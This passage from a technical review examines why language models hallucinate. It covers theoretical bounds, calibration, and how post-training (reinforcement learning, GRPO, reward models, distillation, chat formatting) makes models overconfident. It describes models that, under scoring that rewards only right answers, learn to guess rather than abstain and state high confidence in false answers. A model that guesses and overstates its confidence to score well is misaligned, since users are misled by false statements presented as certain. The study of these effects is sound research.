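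A cleverer training method would not help. The training text holds no information about a missing birthday, so one can imagine that chance picks the right date only after training has ended. Whichever dates the model accepts, it then misclassifies half of this part of the test on average. From this, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound for N training examples that holds with 99% probability:

err ≥ share of questions answered exactly once − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

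Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a share of 20% and δ = 0, the lower bound on the error rate is 18.0% for 100 million birthday statements and 7.7% for one million.

### Why δ should be small in a base model

The argument that next-token training keeps δ small resembles the earlier one about relabelling scores. If we multiply the probabilities of all the accepted texts by a factor s and rescale everything to sum to 1, the slope of the expected log loss at s = 1 is the model's total probability for these texts minus their true share. The absolute value of this slope is δ. For example, if a model assigns 85% probability to texts that make up 80% of the source, δ is 0.05, and reducing s slightly below 1 lowers the loss. If training has already made such simple improvements, δ is near 0.

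A small δ is a weaker requirement than ordinary calibration. Because δ compares totals at a single threshold, errors in opposite directions can cancel, and a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of 0. The argument also needs a small generalisation gap, because it concerns the loss on the whole source, not just on the training sample. In the birthday example, a model that only repeated its training text would have a δ of 0.20.

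A model can have low log loss and still rarely hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala imagine one that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise writes like an ordinary base model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its loss per document is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, higher than the base model's. For a document of 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.007 bits per token. The theorem therefore depends on training to remove even small inefficiencies like this one.

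### Experiments with facts seen once

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which generate each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The 50% rate is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

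They then deliberately made the models miscalibrated by giving extra weight to 312 records, about 6% of a training set. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Giving every record the same extra weight had no effect because the proportions stayed the same.

In a more realistic test, Miao and Kearns trained small versions of two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with seven details each. In one T5 run, 27.65% of the facts appeared once. Two-thirds of the way through training, they began repeating 5% of the biographies ten times, which then made up about a third of the training text. Miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Errors in answers to direct questions stayed roughly level after the change, while in ordinary training they continued to fall slowly.

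The effect depended on the model and the timing:

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, two sizes | Little effect | Less hallucination | Little effect |
| GPT-2, two sizes | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination | Little effect |

Deliberate miscalibration can therefore reduce hallucination, but not reliably. Also, the 40% figure comes from T5, which is less similar in design to current chatbots than GPT-2 is.

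Even where the method reduced hallucination, the models had not necessarily learned more facts. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the models wrote freely, so a model could score better by writing more often about the people whose biographies it had seen ten times. That would not help a user who asked about anyone else. Miao and Kearns warn that the method may make models favour the repeated facts.

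### New statements as the source of error

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model can escape hallucination by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements that are not in its training text. If the training text is all true, a model that never innovates never hallucinates. They prove a near-converse that does not mention calibration. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of statements missing from the training text. With 95% probability,

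hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − 20K/|U|)

If there are 1,000 missing statements for every possible true one, at least 98% of the probability the model gives to new statements falls on false ones. Under these assumptions, miscalibration lowers the hallucination rate substantially only if it makes the model produce fewer new statements, as it does in the abstaining model but not in the 1 January model.

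Das and Srivastava also remove a weakness from one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds. That bound gets weaker as the training text grows, and eventually guarantees nothing, unless all missing statements are assumed to have the same expected frequency. The new bound does not depend on the amount of text, but it divides the missing share of facts by K + 1. With a million possible facts and a missing share of 20%, it guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least 0.00002%. The bound based on the innovation rate is much more informative.

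Their experiments offer limited support. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, and the share of new texts closely tracked the share that judges labeled hallucinations. But the judges, one group of people and four language models, decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true.

### Objections to the assumptions

The most doubtful assumption is that all missing statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that it fails when people have predictable habits. A model could learn that someone eats the same lunch every day and correctly guess what they ate on a day nobody described.

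In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that, under the original assumptions, a model has almost no chance of making a true new statement. They add a set of plausible statements whose chance of being true is well above zero. If that chance is one half, the model makes on average one discovery for every hallucination among these statements. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models trained on data with more facts seen once made more correct discoveries. A high share of facts seen once therefore leads to more new statements, but how many are false depends on the subject.

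The theorem does not easily explain invented book and article references. Most publications appear in several places, such as library lists and authors' web pages, so few should count as facts seen once. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that such errors come from models that store facts less reliably than a database would. The validity test covers these errors too, because a model that represents a subject badly also classifies texts about it badly.

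Counting letters is another example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3 across ten trials, although the right answer is 1. The model reads tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells out the word first, counts reliably. This error does not come from rare facts, and better reasoning can remove it.

Real text also differs from the idealised setting in ways that could raise or lower the floor. False statements in the training text add errors, and so do prompts unlike anything in that text. But documents state many overlapping facts, and several facts about one person may help a model rule out wrong guesses.

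### Models that abstain

The claim in the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. The inequality implies that this system's δ is large if the source usually answers the questions on which the system abstains.

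According to the 2026 version of the argument, post-trained models should not hallucinate and so should be poorly calibrated. This holds only for calibration over statements. The theorem does not rule out a model that abstains on some questions and gives accurate confidence scores for its other answers, although common tests discourage abstaining because they reward guesses.

### Why sampling can expose these errors

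The errors the theorem predicts are among the easiest for output-based detectors to find. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates gives each one a low probability. Ten samples would all be different 88% of the time, which gives the highest possible semantic entropy.

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Each answer has an agreement score of 1/3, and their semantic entropy is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three samples. A detector that flags low agreement would have caught all three. This example is only an illustration, because DeepSeek-V3 is a post-trained model and the theorem concerns base models.

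The 2026 article includes a larger test with the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. Each of four models answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores imply these results, to within about one percentage point:

| Model | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check | Right, one answer | Right, with check |
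|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

One extra sample removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, but it also removed some right answers. Many errors of these post-trained models were therefore still unstable enough for sampling to detect. Most of the remaining errors were cases in which a model judged two wrong answers consistent. The theorem does not limit how common such cases are, because it gives a minimum rate of false statements and does not cover how often a post-trained model repeats them.

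## How post-training raises confidence

Several post-training procedures could turn a well-calibrated base model into an overconfident assistant or reasoning model. Some sharpen the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, while others mainly raise the numerical confidence it states when asked.

### Why maximising reward leads to certainty

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the new model close to the one they started from. Write π(y) for the new model's probability of answer y, π_base(y) for the starting model's, and r(y) for the expected reward. Training then tries to maximise

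Σ π(y) r(y) − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_base(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the best solution is the one at which r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_base(y)) is the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

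Suppose a model gets many questions that it cannot tell apart, each with the same two possible answers. The first answer is right on 60% of them and the second on 40%. The starting model gives the answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so it is calibrated. If a right answer earns one point, the expected rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the first answer by e^(0.2/0.05) = e⁴, or about 55, which raises its probability from 0.6 to about 0.99.

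| β | Probability of the first answer | How often the first answer is right | Accuracy of a sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 60% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 60% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 60% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 60% | 60% |

Sampled answers get more accurate because the model no longer gives the worse answer 40% of the time. But the model now assigns 99% probability to an answer that is right 60% of the time. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so shifting more probability to the better answer always increases it. The absolute error in the earlier example has the same defect, but log loss does not. DPO, which damaged calibration in the Mistral-7B comparison, also aims at an optimum of this form.

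A detector that uses the exact probabilities can correct for this distortion with a new threshold. If the starting model is calibrated and gives one of two answers probability p, the new log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)) + (2p − 1)/β, which increase with p, so the order of the probabilities stays the same. A new threshold helps much less when the detector estimates the probabilities from ten samples. Before training, all ten samples agree on 0.6% of these questions, and afterwards on 89%. On questions where the starting model was 95% sure, they agree almost every time after training. Most questions of both kinds then get an agreement score of 1, so no threshold can separate them.

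### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Reasoning models often go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to each question and computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

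GRPO makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses are right and earn one point each, the right ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so GRPO cannot directly correct an error that the model makes in every sample.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using GRPO with a group size of eight. During training, average confidence, measured by token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance in confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The paper defines confidence as the product of the token probabilities, but values this high for long worked solutions look more like a per-token average.

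They also report a rise in overconfidence error from 0.312 to 0.362. This measure resembles ECE but counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. Their results on five mathematics tests give a more mixed picture:

| Confidence score | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.776 |
| Token probability | After | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
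| Stated confidence | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The figures are averages over the five tests. Two of them differ from the paper's printed averages (0.248 for ECE and 0.796 for AUROC), which do not match its results for the separate tests. Under the paper's formula, overconfidence error cannot exceed ECE because it sums only some of the same terms. The reported values are therefore probably averages over only the answers in overconfident bins.

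ECE fell for both scores because accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. It also fell in nine of ten other combinations of model and test, which used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-8B was already post-trained and overconfident, so there was a large gap between confidence and accuracy that better accuracy could narrow. These results show confidence moving towards 1, but they don't support a general claim that reinforcement learning worsens calibration.

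The fall in AUROC matters more for a detector. After training, stated confidence was hardly better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, and token probabilities did so less well than before on four of the five tests. But on three programming tests, AUROC rose after the same kind of training, from 0.634 to 0.693 in one case and from 0.659 to 0.788 in another, so whether reinforcement learning harms detection seems to depend on the task.

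### Two theoretical claims about this training

Ma and colleagues offer two mathematical explanations. In the first, a proposition they call mode collapse, they claim that without a term that rewards variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. But they show in their appendix that every distribution over correct responses earns the same reward, which contradicts the proposition because it means the objective permits collapse without forcing it. If five differently worded solutions are all correct, a model that gives each a probability of 0.2 earns one point per question, the same as a model that always writes the first.

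The proposition does not cover how training reaches an optimum, so ordinary training may still favour collapse. In a simple model with one adjustable score per response, the gradient for a response's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If two responses are both correct, the score of the more likely one therefore rises faster.

A model that collapses onto a correct response is not overconfident either, because it is right every time. Ma and colleagues argue that the certainty spreads to similar new questions on which the same response is wrong. This is plausible, but they do not derive how far it spreads. The earlier example with two answers explains overconfidence more directly. When a model cannot tell which questions have which answer, and nothing holds it near its starting point, the only optimum is to give the better answer every time.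 Ma and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so only the limited training, about 120 steps, kept the model from moving further from its starting point.

Their second claim is that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration. They give each response y a fixed confidence φ(y) between 0 and 1 and let R(y) be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's overall confidence on a question is the average of φ over its responses. If this exceeds accuracy, and if right responses tend to have higher φ, the direction of training that raises accuracy has a negative inner product with the one that improves calibration:

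inner product = − (slope of the calibration loss in confidence) × Cov(R, φ)

The intuition is that making right responses more common also raises average confidence, which is already too high.

The derivation holds accuracy fixed in the calibration loss, however, while training changes it. Take a model that is right in 40% of its responses, with φ = 0.9 for right ones and 0.8 for wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.84, a gap of 0.44. If training raises accuracy to 50%, average confidence rises to 0.85, but the gap shrinks to 0.35. With squared error as the calibration loss and accuracy allowed to move, the inner product becomes

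2 × (confidence − accuracy) × (Var(R) − Cov(R, φ))

This is never negative for an overconfident model, because φ cannot differ between right and wrong responses by more than 1, which makes Cov(R, φ) at most Var(R). The supposed conflict therefore disappears, which agrees with the fall in ECE in the paper's own experiments. The theorem also does not explain the observed rise in confidence, because it treats each response's confidence as fixed, whereas training raised the token probabilities. Experiments provide better evidence for a conflict, since two existing methods that add calibration to the training objective lost some accuracy.

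### A bias in GRPO's normalisation

Even a reward that is a proper scoring rule can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast events with a random element. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the actual outcome, so honest forecasts should have earned the most.

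The study compared GRPO with two other algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward from each reward, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. Unlike GRPO, neither divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The first test used 10,000 invented questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes", and a minimal model that chose a forecast between 1% and 99%. In the second, Qwen3-4B forecast whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given trait of a cell, with outcomes taken from a laboratory experiment.

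| Algorithm | ECE, invented data | AUROC, invented data | ECE, gene data | AUROC, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic data, the GRPO model forecast 1% for every category whose true rate was below 50% and 99% for every category above it. Accuracy was nearly the same for all the algorithms when forecasts above 50% were counted as "yes". AUROC fell because the model gave the same forecast for categories with true rates of 55% and 95%.

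A group of two forecasts shows how the division causes this. Suppose that an event has a true chance of 70% and the model samples forecasts of 70% and 75%. The 70% forecast has a slightly better average log reward, −0.611 against −0.617. But dividing by the standard deviation always turns two rewards into +1 and −1, however close they are. The 75% forecast gets +1 when the event happens, which is 70% of the time, and −1 otherwise, so its average advantage is 0.4 and the 70% forecast's is −0.4. The higher forecast has the same advantage when the two are 98% and 99%, so training keeps pushing the forecasts up until they reach the limit.

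Larger groups behave similarly. Bereket and Leskovec show that when forecasts cluster above 50%, rewards vary more within a group if the event does not happen than if it does. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. For closely spaced forecasts, they approximate the upward push as proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the event's true probability. The push is positive whenever the event is more likely than not, and it does not depend on the current forecast. Without the division, the push is zero when the forecast equals p.

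The experiments are strong evidence for this cause, because removing the division alone from the algorithm eliminated nearly all the miscalibration. But they tested forecasts of random outcomes. On a mathematics problem with a right-or-wrong reward, the division changes how much weight a question gets but not which responses count as better than average, so it may have had little to do with the rise in confidence that Ma and colleagues measured.

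### Reward models that prefer high confidence

When no program can check an answer, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a network, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use it to score new responses. The reward model receives only text, so it cannot directly reward sharp token probabilities, but it can reward a response for stating high confidence.

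Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for this bias by adding random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to responses from a standard dataset of preferred and rejected responses. When reward models compared two copies of the same response, they consistently favoured the one with the high score, even when people had rejected the response. When the rejected response had the high score and the preferred response the low one, the models chose the rejected response much more often than they did without scores.

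Before one open model was trained with PPO and another with DPO, both stated a wide range of confidence scores on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Afterward, most of their scores were near the top of the scale. Across six sets of questions, PPO usually raised accuracy but worsened both the ECE and the AUROC of stated confidence.

This before-and-after comparison alone would not prove that the reward model caused the change. Leng and colleagues also ran PPO with a reward model they had retrained to prefer high confidence scores on good responses and low confidence scores on bad ones. This run produced better calibration than the one with the original reward model, even when both used prompts that asked for a confidence score. The reward model's bias is therefore a likely cause, at least for the two model families they trained, at sizes of seven or eight billion parameters.

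### Learning from a teacher with more information

Developers also post-train models by distillation, training a student model to imitate a teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher scores each token. The teacher can be the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that a student trained this way learns the teacher's certainty without having the evidence behind it.

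The argument is simplest for stated confidence. Suppose a student answers 40% of a set of questions correctly, while its teacher, which is given the solutions, answers 95% correctly. Stated confidence near 95% is justified for the teacher but about 55 points too high for the student. Zhang and colleagues prove that whenever the extra information helps, the teacher's chance of success is on average too high a target for the student's confidence.

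They also prove that useful extra information makes the teacher's responses less varied than the question alone would justify, and infer that the student's probabilities sharpen too. The theorem does not show by how much. In the earlier example, the first answer is right on 60% of the questions. The student minimises the average KL divergence from its own probabilities to the teacher's, so it learns a rescaled geometric average of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher always gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the student gives the first answer 0.71. If the teacher gives the right answer 0.999, the student gives the first answer 0.80. The student becomes overconfident but keeps some uncertainty. If the training measured the divergence in the opposite direction, the student would learn 0.60, which matches how often the first answer is right.

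Zhang and colleagues tested two distillation methods, SDFT and SDPO, on two open models. The figures below show average stated confidence, with how far it exceeds accuracy in brackets.

| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 0.897 (59 points) | 0.972 (48) | 0.935 (13) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.971 (32) | 0.996 (32) | 0.973 (31) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 0.831 (49) | 0.882 (43) | 0.949 (32) |
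| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.911 (37) | 0.981 (31) | 0.985 (31) |

Confidence rose in all eight comparisons, as the theory predicts, but accuracy rose more, so overconfidence fell each time, sometimes only slightly. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, SDFT raised accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1% and lowered ECE from 0.587 to 0.486. The models were already very overconfident before distillation and mostly stayed that way, so distillation is a poor explanation of how they became overconfident.

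### The chat format and the ownership effect

The chat format also affects confidence. It marks which text comes from the user and which comes from the assistant, and post-trained models learn to write the assistant's part. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of this format from that of the training itself by testing each of their six post-trained models twice on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They used the chat format once and the base model's plain prompt once. ECE here covers the probabilities of all four options, not only the chosen one.

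| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, ECE rose by 0.131 from the base model to the post-trained model with the same prompt, and by another 0.027 with the chat format. Post-training therefore accounts for about five-sixths of the increase. Accuracy also rose at these two steps, by 3.7 and 1.1 percentage points, so lower accuracy cannot explain the worse calibration. Each of the six models also had a higher ECE in its post-trained chat version than in its base version when the researchers asked for confidence in a given option, whether through P(True), a percentage or a phrase such as "very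 high".

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's part of the conversation or the user's message. Models were more confident in the answer when it appeared to be their own.

| Method | Extra confidence in the "own" answer, six open models | Extra ECE, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
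|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 | 11.2 points |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 0.261 | 22.2 points |

The effect also appeared, though it was usually weaker, on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without answer options. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, would have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in the user's answer.

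A model could reasonably be more confident in an answer it had chosen, because models usually pick the option to which they assign the highest probability. In this experiment, though, the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, so an option's appearance there was no evidence that it was right. The only real weakness is that the two prompts also differed slightly in wording. For instance, one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

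The finding suggests that calibration can be improved without retraining by presenting the model's answer in a new prompt, as part of the user's message, and asking for confidence in it. This lowers ECE by the amounts in the table. The original P(True) prompt is similar, since it presents the answer as a proposal. It is less certain that the change helps a detector, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC. If it lowered confidence equally for all answers, their ranking would stay the same. However, some wrong answers got up to 60% confidence when presented as the model's own and almost none when presented as the user's, so lowering their scores could improve the ranking.

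### Confidence that ignores the answer

A model's stated confidence can be almost unrelated to its answer. In tests on open models with seven to nine billion parameters, the distribution of stated confidence was usually nearly the same after a right answer as after a wrong answer to the same question. Confidence stayed high even when meaningless filler replaced the answer. The models seemed to base their confidence more on the question than on their answer.

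Another sign is that models' average confidence in the four MMLU options added up to more than 100%, although exactly one option is right. In the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. A total of 300% means that the model is not weighing the options against one another.

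Confidence of this kind can still reflect how hard a question is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, for their confidence on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, and accuracy rose with confidence. But confidence changed less with difficulty than accuracy did. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems and when judging whether given answers were hallucinated, and most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people, and it appears whenever confidence is imperfectly correlated with accuracy.

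One of the six sets varied difficulty while keeping the task the same. The researchers gave a model a person's sex and current age, asked it to guess the age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They computed the actual chance from US life tables. For the one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual chance was 9.6%.

The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on this task than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. The reasoning models' average confidence of 53.5% was close to their score of 54.2%. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, so this is evidence that it does not always produce overconfident statements. However, the task may favour reasoning models because they can estimate a chance of survival step by step, whereas no such calculation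 gives the chance that a model has remembered a name correctly.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training can also increase the number of wrong answers by discouraging a model from saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues trace this to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the chance of being right is c, a guess earns c points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever c is above zero. For example, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

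A test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing over abstaining. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. If one abstains on the other 40 and the second guesses and gets 4 right, the second wins by 64 points to 60, although it has made 36 false statements and the first has made none. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

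Kalai and colleagues propose that a test's instructions state a confidence threshold t and that the test deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability c of being right then earns c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 0.9. With a penalty of 1 point, the model that guesses scores 28, and the one that abstains still scores 60. Without a stated threshold, a model would have no information about how much caution the test rewards. They also want these penalties in the main tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the others rewarded guessing.

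Test scores affect a model indirectly, through the choices of developers who want high scores. Kalai and colleagues argue for this link, which is plausible, but do not test it. Training with the same right-or-wrong reward affects the model more directly. Suppose a starting model guesses on half of its hardest questions, abstains on the other half, and is right on 10% of its guesses. If a guess is treated as a single option, the formula for the KL-regularised optimum with β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of guessing by e², so the trained model guesses on 88% of these questions. If wrong answers scored −1 instead of 0, the expected reward for a guess would be −0.8, and the model would almost never guess.

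Reward maximisation first makes a model guess more often, then concentrates its guesses on whichever answer is right slightly more often than the rest. Together, these effects risk producing more confident errors. More guessing alone does not necessarily do so, because repeated samples can still expose a guess if the model spreads its probability over many answers.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, created AA-Omniscience for a similar reason. This test of factual knowledge deducts points for wrong answers because, the firm says, models and their developers otherwise have an incentive to attempt every question. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which the news article *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct,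 including refusals. This is roughly how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

The rate can differ widely between models. According to the same article, it was 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. Both went through post-training, so post-training alone does not determine how often a model guesses.

A model with a low rate can still make many errors overall. If one model knows 90 of 100 answers and guesses wrongly on 5 of the other 10, and another knows 40 and guesses wrongly on 30 of the other 60, both have a rate of 50%, but the second makes six times as many false statements.

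The rate also measures abstention, not calibration. A model that answers every question with 10% confidence and is right 10% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its rate would be 100%. A model that almost always abstains when it does not know the answer would have a low rate, but could still state 99% confidence in its few wrong answers.

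## Confident errors that output-based detectors miss

An output-based detector can catch a wrong answer only if wrong answers look different from right ones in the model's output. Each kind of score relies on a different sign of doubt and misses a different kind of error.

| Score | Assumption about wrong answers | Error that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Their tokens are less likely | A false answer made of likely tokens |
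| Agreement, semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT | They change from sample to sample | The same false answer in every sample |
| Stated confidence, P(True) | The model rates them lower when asked | A false answer that the model rates highly |

The same error may not defeat all three detectors. If a model words one false answer in ten different ways, each wording has a low token probability, but the semantic entropy is 0. Drawing more samples does little to expose a false answer that the model strongly prefers. If the model gives that answer with probability 0.9, ten samples will all repeat it 35% of the time. At 0.99, they will do so 90% of the time, and it takes 69 samples to have an even chance of seeing at least one different answer.

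### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model may be confident in a false answer because it learned a false fact. To exclude such cases, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied only questions that the model can answer correctly. They tested seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (real Google searches).

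A model counted as knowing an answer if it gave the reference answer all six times it was asked the question, with three worked examples in the prompt. In one attempt it always chose the most likely token, and in the other five it sampled at a temperature of 0.5.

The researchers then asked the same questions in different settings. The Child prompt opens with a pupil who wants help with a big school project. The Alice-Bob prompt describes two students taking a hard test that they only need to pass. It adds that guessing is better than not answering and contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes. The researchers counted a wrong answer in either setting as a hallucination despite knowledge. Because exact matching can reject correct answers, they also removed synonyms and near-matches of the correct answer, which cut 10% to 45% of the cases.

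These errors are uncommon. In the Child setting, the base model Mistral-7B gave 691 of them on TriviaQA, compared with 18,916 right answers.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the answer's first token, ignoring openers such as "The answer is";
- the gap between that probability and the probability of the second most likely token, which is small when two answers compete closely;
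- semantic entropy over ten samples at temperature 1.

For each measure they needed a line between certain and uncertain answers. They chose the threshold t that gives the smallest value of

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

They calculated the threshold on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the test stricter. In the natural mix, Mistral-7B gives about 27 right answers for every wrong one, so the best threshold would be low to avoid flagging right answers, and more errors would count as certain.

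Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations scored above the best threshold, depending on the model, the setting and the measure. Moving the threshold would not reduce total mistakes on the balanced sample, because the researchers had already chosen the best one. Errors remain because some wrong answers score as high as right ones.

In the paper, post-trained (instruction-tuned) models gave their wrong answers with higher probabilities than base models did. In the Child setting, about 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's had a probability of at least 0.9. In one example, the post-trained Mistral named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book with a probability of 0.99 and a semantic entropy of almost 0, though it had earlier answered Scholastic.

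Some published examples are not clearly errors. When asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, Gemma changed its answer from "biodiversity" to "species richness", which is the correct ecological term. Another Gemma model named Molly Parker instead of June Lockhart as the mother in *Lost in Space*, but both actresses played the part, in different versions of the series. Grading mistakes like these inflate the count of confident errors, since a correct answer is likely to have a high confidence score.

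### Testing whether confident errors are noise

Any imperfect score gives some wrong answers high values by chance. If that were the whole explanation, the confident errors in one setting should say little about which errors are confident in another. Simhi and colleagues therefore compared the confident errors from the Child and Alice-Bob settings using Jaccard similarity:

similarity = (questions in both sets) / (questions in at least one set)

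For example, two sets of 100 questions that share 44 have a similarity of 44/156, or 28%. The researchers found about the same similarity, 28.2%, for the base Mistral model on TriviaQA when they measured certainty by token probability. For comparison, they drew 10,000 pairs of random subsets of the same sizes from all the hallucinations in the two settings, and these had an average similarity of 5.1%. For all the models and measures, the overlap exceeded chance by a similarly large margin.

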